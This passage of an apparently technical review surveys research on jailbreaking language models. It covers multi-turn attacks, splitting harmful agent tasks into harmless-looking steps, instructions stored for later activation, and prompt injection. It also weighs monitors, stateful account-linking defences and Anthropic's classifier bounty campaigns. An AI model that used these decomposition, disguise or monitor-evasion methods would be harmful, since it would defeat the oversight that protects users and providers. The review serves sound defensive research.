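Cisco's sample sizes are large enough to separate Grok from Claude but not to rank the models in between precisely. Each model faced about 466 conversational attacks on average. For GPT-5.4, that gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the attacks were independent. If attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the effective sample would be closer to the 97 conversations per model, and the margin could reach 9 points. Six models had rates between 11.2% and 13.5%, so their order means little. Most results for one model on one harm category rest on five attacks, so a single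 success changes the rate by 20 points. Conley and Chang warn against reading those results as stable estimates.

The retry calculation also depends on how precisely the single-prompt rates are measured. GPT-5.4's rate of 2.74% is about 55 successes in 2,006 prompts, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. That margin alone would put the predicted chance of at least one success in ten independent tries anywhere from about 19% to 30%.

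Zhang and colleagues ran three attacks, different from Cisco's, on 21 models. Cisco had also tested four of those models, so the study is a useful check on the model comparison.

| Model | Cisco, in conversation | MT-JailBench, range over three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 1% to 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 3% to 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 40% to 64% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 43% | 50% to 81% |

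Both studies found the two Claude models much harder to jailbreak than Gemini and Grok. Cisco found Gemini far more vulnerable than Grok, but Grok did worse under two of the three attacks in MT-JailBench. So the large differences between models are probably real, while the order of models with similar rates depends on the attack. A low result under one attack is also weak evidence of safety, since one attack jailbroke Claude Sonnet 4.5 3% of the time and another 31%.

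### Bare models and finished products

Cisco aimed to measure models rather than products. Conley and Chang state that their results don't describe a deployed service with its own instructions, content filters or other controls. But someone testing a closed model through the developer's interface can't always tell what else is running. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results for closed models may include the effects of the developer's safeguards, such as GPT-5's safety classifiers.

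Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" and that the base model sets the floor for any product built on it. The first claim is sound, but the second needs qualification, because a weak model with a good output check can be safer than a stronger model without one. If a check blocked 95% of harmful replies from Grok without reasoning, the attack success rate would fall from 88.3% to about 4.4%, below the 11.2% for an unprotected Claude Opus 4.5. This estimate assumes that the check works equally well on every kind of harmful reply, which Karne's results give reason to doubt.

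Not every check is enough to stop these attacks. In MT-JailBench, the strongest attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 3 70B, and still on 84% when the researchers added an experimental monitor that follows the dialogue. Both the model and the monitor are much less advanced than what large developers now use, so the result is weak evidence about commercial systems, which human testers have attacked with the classifiers switched on. It does show that a monitor can be given the whole conversation and still miss most attacks.

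## Benchmarks of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps

In a successful multi-turn attack, at least one reply usually contains something the model should have withheld. A decomposition attack can succeed without any such reply. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it formally. A user who wants a harmful outcome *h* sends requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ such that

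q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, while qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The symbol ⊨ means that the requests on its left are enough to achieve *h*, and ⊭ means they are not. Ana's six questions about trams and the euro fit the definition because it takes all six answers to single out Lisbon from 64 cities.

Under this definition, a step may still be harmful as long as it doesn't achieve the whole goal. For example, if an agent steals a password and later uses it to steal money, stealing the password counts as a step. Kothamasu and colleagues require every step to be harmless by itself. Checks on single requests should catch more of the attacks that meet only the looser definition, so results from the two kinds of benchmark are hard to compare.

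### The same tasks, whole and split

Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents in a mock company with a code repository, a database, file storage and a chat system. Almost half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A language model split the tasks into 1,522 steps, an average of six per task.

Three guard models then classified each step without seeing the rest of its task, and labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the steps harmless. A human annotator agreed with their labels on 95% to 99% of a sample of 150 steps. The labels were therefore mostly correct for individual steps, which is the situation the composition argument describes.

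An attacker has to get every step past the guard, though. If a guard flags 3% of steps and the flags are independent, it will flag at least one step in

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

of six-step tasks. An operator could act on such flags only if the guard flagged ordinary office work much less often than 3% of the time. DecompBench cannot show whether it does, because all of its tasks are harmful.

The researchers also gave every task to seven models acting as agents, first whole and then one step at a time. They erased the conversation between steps but kept any changes to files and databases. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused at least one step.

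| Model | Whole task refused | Whole task completed | Split task refused | Split task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

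Six of the seven models refused about nine in ten tasks when given them whole, but no more than one in six when the tasks were split into harmless-looking steps. They completed hardly any of the whole tasks, but between 43% and 68% of the split ones.

Weaker refusals explain only part of the increase in the table. Splitting a task also makes it easier to complete, because someone else has already planned the work. GPT-5-mini attempted about 12% of the unsplit tasks and completed none of them. Qwen3-Coder, which refused relatively few tasks in either form, completed about 21% of the unsplit tasks it attempted and 33% of the split ones.

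*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested splitting on multiple-choice questions, with a weaker model combining the stronger model's answers. Splitting lowered accuracy when the stronger model was willing to answer a question directly, but raised it greatly when the stronger model refused. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the forbidden biology questions when asked directly. An attacker reached 45% by splitting the questions and 19% with the best conventional jailbreak. On models that refused less, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, conventional jailbreaks did at least as well as splitting.

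The two most recent closed models in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies. Kothamasu and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and attribute this to overthinking, but their figures suggest that refusals also contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks than GPT-5-mini and refused 11 points more. Claude Opus 5 completed 25 points fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5 and refused 8 points more. These differences are approximate because each of the larger models had only one run. They suggest some progress in refusing split tasks, but a defender can't rely on failures caused by overthinking, which may disappear in the next model.

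Refusal rates also depend on how well the tasks split. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of the models on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier collection of tasks from benchmarks not designed for splitting. The models refused 7% to 24% of these tasks when split, compared with 2% to 6% in DecompBench. An attacker whose task splits badly would probably meet more refusals than the table shows.

The control was a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It attempted all 253 whole tasks and completed none, so an attacker would gain something from the stronger models. Each agent started every step with no memory of the previous ones, and the guards read each step alone. The study does not measure how well a provider could detect the attacks from its records.

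### Instructions stored for later

In deferred activation, the meaning is also spread over several places, but one of them is storage, such as the family calendar where Ana left her list of shops. The calendar entry contains a rule that the assistant has not yet acted on, and the conversation a week later contains a question about breakfast and a recommendation for a bakery, so a check on only one of them covers only part of the meaning.

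The assistant loads the rule from the calendar, so her question contains none of the rule's wording, and no single message contains enough evidence for a check to flag it. Flagging every stored rule would be impractical because companies store many similar-looking instructions for their assistants, such as a note to use a certain template whenever someone asks for an invoice.

A monitor could judge what the assistant does next, as well as read what it loads from storage. If a stored instruction makes an agent email a file to a stranger, the monitor can see that action however the instruction arrived. This would not work for Ana's code, since the only action is recommending a bakery.

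DecompBench includes some sequences with stored instructions, but the guard results combine them with all the other steps, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often guards miss deferred activation.

Pramod and colleagues tested a related case, prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in an email or another document that the agent reads. The user's own message is innocent, as in deferred activation, but the agent acts on the planted instruction immediately. The researchers compared monitors by the area under the curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5. Ant Group used the same measure for tokens, while Pramod and colleagues applied it to whole transcripts.

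Two of their monitors used the same language model and could read the entire transcript so far. The monitor that judged only the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.52 for the one that judged whether the tasks in the conversation were malicious.

The difference is so large because the harmless transcripts also contained the planted instruction, which the agent refused to follow. The monitor that judged the tasks gave its highest score to at least 63% of these harmless transcripts, because it reacted to the planted text but could not tell whether the agent had obeyed it. This is good evidence for judging actions when the instruction comes from outside the conversation, but weaker evidence about deferred activation, where the stored text may no longer be in the monitor's view when the agent acts.

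### Monitors that remember earlier requests

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor for decomposition attacks. After each new request, a language model rereads the requests so far and estimates how likely they are to serve a harmful goal.

Pramod and colleagues retested Chen and colleagues' prompts alongside other monitor designs, 17 configurations in all, on their own benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts. The benchmark includes 582 harmful split tasks, 583 harmless multi-step tasks, versions of the harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in, and transcripts in which the agent refuses. The simplest of Chen and colleagues' prompts had an AUC of 0.945 on split tasks. It flagged 94% of the harmful transcripts at a threshold that allowed false alarms on at most 10% of the harmless ones.

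Comparing two of the other monitors gives a cleaner estimate of what memory adds, because both judged the assistant's current action. The one that read only the current message flagged 78% of the harmful transcripts, and the one that read the whole transcript so far flagged 94%, so memory helps. But 78% is high for a monitor without memory, which suggests that many of these tasks contain a step that looks harmful by itself, as the looser definition allows.

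A false-positive rate of 10% is too high for blocking ordinary traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 is a decomposition attack. Among 100,000 conversations, the monitor would catch 94 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,990 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

Rereading is also expensive. For a conversation of *n* messages with *L* tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes *nL* tokens. One that rereads the conversation after every message processes

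L · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. The harmful split tasks averaged about 30 messages. At 100 tokens per message, that is 3,000 tokens for the monitor without memory and 46,500 for the one that rereads, about 15 times as many. A provider can offset some of this with a smaller model. Pramod and colleagues found that two monitors with access to the full transcript kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks even with a model of only 2 billion parameters.

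A sequential monitor that reads only one conversation cannot connect steps spread across several. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore keep a buffer for each user. One model scores every request for harmfulness, and the buffer stores the user's 30 highest-scoring requests from all conversations. When a new request arrives, another model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the system blocks that user's later requests.

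Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones. Suppose Ana spreads her six questions evenly over 300 requests, one every 50 requests. A window of the last 30 requests would contain at most one of her questions. A buffer of the 30 most suspicious requests would keep all six as long as no more than 24 harmless requests scored higher.

With Llama 3 70B as the model that reads the buffer, the AUC rose from 0.71 for separate requests to 0.86 for users. With a small guard model that the researchers had fine-tuned on such attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a model that can reason about the requests together. The method requires one extra model call per request. Brown and colleagues report the trade-off between detection and false alarms as curves, without recommending one setting. They also found that every classifier's false-positive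 rate rose considerably when harmful users had mostly harmless requests in their histories.

The buffer has another weakness. It assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account, and a new account starts with an empty buffer. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, try to connect requests without relying on accounts. Their system works in several steps:

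1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content, and assigns it to a group of similar requests from any account.
3. If the request is suspicious, or if its group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the new request.

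The researchers tested the system on simulated cyberattacks, each divided among several agents and hidden in harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the system blocked any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Ordinary monitor | Monitor that groups requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% caught, 2.72% false positives | 81.1% to 87.2% caught, 2.35% to 3.09% false positives |
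| 100 | 55% caught, 1.47% false positives | 65.8% caught, 1.47% false positives |

The grouping improved detection in both settings and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But the system caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic, and real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The false-positive rate, 1.47%, is still high. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 147,000 of them, compared with 10,000 at the 0.1% Anthropic allowed in its classifier tests.

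Six testers with full knowledge of the system then spent two months attacking it, and the researchers used the weaknesses they found to improve it. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused similar attempts across sessions and accounts. The researchers concede that an attacker can still disguise the steps with enough effort.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a service that cannot link an attacker's accounts needs measures beyond screening requests, such as reliable identity checks, to stop these attacks reliably without blocking many harmless users. Identity checks would still miss any steps sent to another company's model. Real attackers have already divided harmful campaigns into innocent-looking steps.

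### The harm window

The detection rates so far count a flag anywhere in a transcript. Pramod and colleagues also ask whether the monitor raised it at a useful time. To do this, they mark three messages in each harmful transcript:

- *E*, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful;
- *O*, the first message in which it commits to the user's harmful goal;
- *O*ₑₓₑ꜀, the first tool call at or after *O*, which carries out the goal.

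The harm window runs from *E* to *O*ₑₓₑ꜀, including both. If σₜ is the monitor's suspicion score at message *t* and θ is the threshold, the first flag comes at

t* = min { t : σₜ ≥ θ }.

The monitor gets credit for a transcript only if *t*\* is inside the window. A flag before or after the window gets no credit.

Suppose the family has told its assistant to keep the bookings private, and Ana uses the assistant to update a shared packing list. Three monitors score the conversation from 1 to 10. The first reads the whole conversation and judges whether the requests have a harmful purpose. The second also reads the whole conversation but scores only the assistant's actions, not messages from Ana or the tools. The third reads each message separately. The scores in this example are invented.

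| Message | What happens | Judges purpose | Judges actions | Reads one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks for a packing list for a weekend away | 2 | – | 1 |
| 2 | The assistant writes a general list | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Ana asks it to add her flight number for a luggage label | 7 | – | 2 |
| 4 | The assistant says it will copy the number from the bookings (*E*) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | It calls a tool that copies the number to the list | 7 | 5 | 2 |
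| 6 | The tool confirms the change | 7 | – | 1 |
| 7 | Ana asks it to add the city where that flight lands | 9 | – | 2 |
| 8 | The assistant says it will look up the city and add it (*O*) | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 9 | It calls a tool that finds the city and adds it (*O*ₑₓₑ꜀) | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | The tool confirms that the list now includes "Lisbon" | 9 | – | 9 |

The harm window runs from message 4 to 9. With a threshold of 6, the monitor that evaluates purpose raises its first flag at message 3, before the assistant has done anything wrong. The monitor that evaluates actions raises its first flag at message 8, in time to keep Lisbon off the list. The monitor that evaluates single messages raises its first flag at message 10, when Ana can already read the city's name.

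The three monitors are equally good by AUC, which compares only the highest score in each transcript. Here that score is 9 for all three. If none of them scores a harmless transcript above 4, each has a perfect AUC of 1 and catches every attack like this one without a false alarm. Only the monitor that judges actions gets credit for timing.

The threshold also affects the timing. If the operator raises it to 8, the monitor that judges purpose first flags message 7, which is inside the window. But it would then miss any attack that it never scored above 7. Choosing a threshold for good timing can therefore reduce the share of attacks that a monitor catches.

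### Early alarms in the benchmark

The monitors in the Oxford benchmark also had this problem on split tasks. The results below all use Google's Gemma 4 as the monitoring model. For each of the two percentages, the researchers separately chose the best threshold that kept false alarms on harmless transcripts at or below 10%.

| Monitor | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
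|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the current message's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything, judges purpose | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything, judges actions | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts suspicious quotations, then judges them | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the second-worst timing. Almost all of the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that they often concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had appeared in the transcript.

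Whether an early flag is a failure depends on what the operator does with it. Blocking Ana at message 3 would have kept the destination secret, which is better for her family than a flag at message 10, but the metric scores the two alike. It also gives no credit for flagging the user's request if the harm window opens with the assistant's reply. Most of the early flags from the monitor that read everything and judged purpose were of this kind, and after correcting for them, its timing was comparable to that of the version that judged actions. When the researchers started the window four messages earlier, the five monitors they compared gained 14 to 27 percentage points.

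The metric identifies a real risk, because someone with an innocent purpose, such as a traveller who just wants a luggage label, might begin in the same way as an attacker. The benchmark's false-positive rate only partly measures this risk, since its harmless transcripts are ordinary tasks rather than tasks that begin like an attack but stay innocent. Monitors that flag early could therefore disturb more harmless users in practice than the 10% limit suggests.

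The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the evaluation transcripts. When they set the thresholds using separate harmless transcripts, the share of timely flags from the Gemma monitors on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

The window's exact position is also uncertain. A language model chose *E* for each split task, and a model from another company chose the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts. The median window was ten messages long, so small disagreements would not affect a flag in the middle, but they could change the credit for flags near the start, where many of the early flags were.

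The researchers showed one model the harmful goal and had it write all the agents' replies and tool results for the split tasks. This could have made the harm unnaturally obvious. To check, they had the model rewrite 50 harmful transcripts without seeing the goal, and a monitor flagged 40 of the rewrites, compared with 42 of the originals. Showing the model the goal seems to have had little effect on detection, at least for that monitor. But the transcripts are fixed, so the benchmark cannot measure how well the monitors would detect an attacker who changes tactics after being blocked.

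Refusals also caused false alarms. The researchers copied the beginnings of harmful transcripts and added a refusal at the point where the agent would first have done something harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. The flags cause needless interruptions for an operator that uses them to stop dangerous actions. An operator looking for users who keep trying to split up a harmful task might want to keep them, because the refused request is part of the pattern.

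## Human red-teaming of complete safeguard systems

In red-teaming, developers invite people to attack a complete system made up of the model's trained refusals, the classifiers around it and the software that connects them. This tests the safeguards against people who change tactics after every refusal, which fixed transcripts cannot do. Anthropic has published red-teaming results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The older versions judge messages and replies separately and the newer ones judge them together, so the results provide direct evidence on whether judging them together helps against disguised replies.

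### How a paid campaign works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the procedure that Anthropic's later campaigns mostly followed. Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for people who report security flaws), and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer them. Anthropic described the system's design to them. For most of the programme, they could revise a submission once after learning which of its answers had passed.

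The bounty targets universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs good answers about most of them. Under the stricter of the study's two standards, the best participant got detailed answers to 60% of questions. At that rate, an attacker facing ten independent steps with no second tries would have a 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% chance of getting a detailed answer at every step. Sharma and colleagues present a similar model as an illustration rather than an estimate.

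Language models do the grading, in four steps:

1. A version of the model without safety training answers each target question several times.
2. A language model turns the key details in those answers into a checklist, the rubric.
3. A grading model counts how many of the details a submitted reply contains.
4. The reply passes if it scores at least half the unprotected model's average.

Suppose the rubric for Ana's trip lists 12 details, and an unprotected assistant gives ten of them on average. The pass mark is then five. A reply with the airline, the departure time, the luggage allowance, the hotel's breakfast hours and the weather forecast would pass without naming Lisbon. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar problem in their best submissions, some of which earned points just by being long. They believe that many high-scoring replies were much less useful than an unprotected model's answers.

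Later campaigns used eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five. They compare systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because the campaigns differed in size.

Some queries take much more effort than others. In the last of these campaigns, participants made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. Many of these were probably automated or small variations on earlier attempts. When effort is measured in queries, a participant who sends a thousand useless variations makes the system look safer without testing it any harder.

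### The first generation as a baseline

The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic had a language model generate examples of each kind and used the examples to train an input classifier and a streaming output classifier. It also trained the input classifier to block messages that try to set up a code for the reply. The first generation therefore already had a defence against two-phase output formats, but it depended on the input classifier recognising the set-up, because the output classifier had no access to the key to the code.

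A prototype withstood the first bounty programme. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none of their 113 reports passed on all ten questions. One report seemed to pass at first, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply. That attack would have counted as stopped in an offline test of the classifier.

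The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the prototype's success is weak evidence about systems that people would use.

Anthropic then built a less strict version and tested it automatically. On 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's post on the method (2025). The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant.

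The 86% is not a typical attacker's success rate, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. On a sample of prompts from the human campaign, the safety-trained model without classifiers gave a passing answer only 14% of the time. Sharma and colleagues suspect that participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The prototype's input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding its output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Despite the very different starting rates, the classifiers stopped similar shares of the otherwise successful attacks, about 95% in the automated test and 96% in this one, though the 96% comes from the very strict prototype.

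### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal. Anthropic had introduced prize money on the third day, so the late successes may reflect accumulated work, the money or both. Disguising the content was among the most successful strategies.

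Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and update the system. But some real attackers may be more determined than people competing for a prize. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks in their own programme.

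The grader sometimes mishandled disguised answers. It refused to grade about 10% of submissions on one question, and roughly 1% of those would have passed if Anthropic had rerun them with extra steps to undo the disguise. Across all questions, a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes, so these errors probably had little effect.

### Two weaknesses and a classifier that reads both sides

Further testing showed that the first generation was vulnerable to reconstruction attacks, which scatter a harmful request through harmless text, and to output obfuscation attacks, which disguise the reply. The exchange classifier addresses both by reading the reply together with the conversation. It can detect a scattered request once the model reassembles it, and it can read a disguised reply alongside the message that explains the disguise. Its earlier training as an input classifier also helped,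 because reassembled requests often look like the codes it had learned to block.

To compare the designs, Anthropic ran a bounty campaign on each. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the pair of separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was a little under half that of the pair, at 0.0088 per thousand queries compared with 0.0187. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities succeeded on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of these. Only one of the two found against the exchange classifier succeeded on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

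The exchange classifier required 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. It used the larger Claude Haiku 3.5 to check the replies along with the messages, whereas a small language model had previously checked the replies. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust, so some of the improvement could come from the larger model rather than from access to the full exchange. A fairer test would give the same model the replies alone in one campaign and the full exchanges in another.

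### The cascade and the production system

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so a provider can save computation by checking them cheaply and saving the expensive classifier for suspicious cases. This is a two-stage cascade. In Anthropic's version, both stages read the whole exchange. The first costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The cost, relative to running the second stage on everything, is

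1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43,

and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it.

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flagged exchange is only sent to the second stage for another check. But if the first stage misses an attack, the second stage never checks it. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests.

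The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, so much of the saving does not come from having two stages.

The production system replaces the first stage with the linear probe from the offline tests. It works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
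2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

The combined score is

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system refuses when the combined score *z* is above 0. A teacher pairs cities with shops for a vocabulary game, and the probe gives the exchange a score of 1, which is high enough to send it to the classifier. The classifier classifies the game as harmless and scores it −3, so *z* is −0.8 and the reply continues. Ana's exchange also gets 1 from the probe, but the classifier detects the link between her list and the secret and scores it 4, so *z* is 2.35 and the system stops the reply.

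Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a new system normally scores traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Participants in the bounty campaign against this system found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The table compares all four systems. Its intervals are calculated from the counts, and its other figures come from Cunningham and colleagues (ICLR 2026).

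| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval | Computation, first system = 100 | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
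| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large and doesn't depend on rare events. Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% figure from early 2025. Compared with the first system in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the production system refuses more traffic than either the exchange classifier or the cascade.

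### What such small counts can establish

The number of vulnerabilities found in a campaign depends partly on luck. The table's intervals come from the exact method for a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The interval is 0.010 to 0.032 for the first system and 0.001 to 0.032 for the second. The second interval contains the first, so the exchange classifier could be much better than the older pair, equally good or somewhat worse.

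A direct test gives a similar answer. Suppose the two systems were equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 24.5% chance of turning up in its campaign. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 · 0.245 · 0.755¹⁴ + 105 · 0.245² · 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

A difference at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would arise by luck about one time in four. The same calculation for the production system, with one of 14 vulnerabilities, gives about 15%. Anthropic would need roughly 2 million queries per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate, with the usual 5% limit on false discoveries.

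All three newer systems read the whole exchange, so it is reasonable to pool their results. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the rates were equal, a result this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence, but the three systems differ, and the decision to pool them came after the results were known.

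These calculations also treat the vulnerabilities as independent. One skilled participant may find several related attacks, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

The campaigns also used different models. The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade protected Claude Opus 4, and the production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues do not think that changing the model affected their first comparison much, because the earlier study found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That is plausible, but a stronger model might refuse more attacks by itself or follow complicated disguised requests more accurately.

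Anthropic also changed the bounty for the cascade and the production system. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrow ones, and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. It also replaced four of the eight target questions. The higher rewards and extra information should have helped attackers, so the two later systems may be more robust than their rates suggest. The new questions could have made the task easier or harder, because questions vary in difficulty. In the first bounty programme, the easiest question had more than 30 successful reports and the hardest had four.

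Discovery times have a similar problem. The single vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum time of the four systems. But the minimum tends to be shorter when there are more discoveries. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 independent discoveries would take 30 / 13 ≈ 2.3 hours on average. The longer minimum is therefore partly due to finding only one vulnerability, and it adds little information beyond the count.

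The theoretical case for the exchange classifier is stronger than the evidence from these campaigns, which is compatible with that case but leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has itself called red-teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

### Universal jailbreaks outside the bounty

No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got a model protected by the cascade to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

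This should also affect how much confidence anyone places in the production system. Its participants found no jailbreak that passed on all eight questions, even at half the detail of an unprotected model. But 1,736 hours is only about what one full-time employee works in a year. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, a campaign of that length would still have a 5% chance of finding none when the true rate was one every

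1,736 / 3.0 ≈ 580 hours.

Ten full-time testers would do that much testing in less than two weeks. Experts with better tools could be faster, as the cascade showed.

### Results from government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI did much of this testing with the developers' cooperation. It reports that its work on biological risks with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to build universal jailbreaks.

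AISI measures progress in safeguards by how long its experts take to jailbreak a system. They needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological questions on one system. They had to develop a new jailbreak for a system released six months later, which took more than seven hours. This increase of about 40-fold comes from comparing just two systems, and AISI found that some other recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

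Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Anthropic's campaigns tested questions about weapons, the area its classifiers are meant to cover, so their low vulnerability rates are weak evidence of how well the same models resist requests on other subjects.

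These times aren't comparable with the 27 to 100 hours in Anthropic's campaigns. AISI's testers are specialists who attack many systems, while the bounty participants ranged from researchers to newcomers and estimated their own hours. The systems and the standards for success also differed.

More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public competition on attacking AI agents, AISI found that a model's score on GPQA, the science test from the disguise experiments, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into defences. It also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitor does not. An exchange classifier sees the whole conversation but has the same problem if it can't understand the language or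 encoding.

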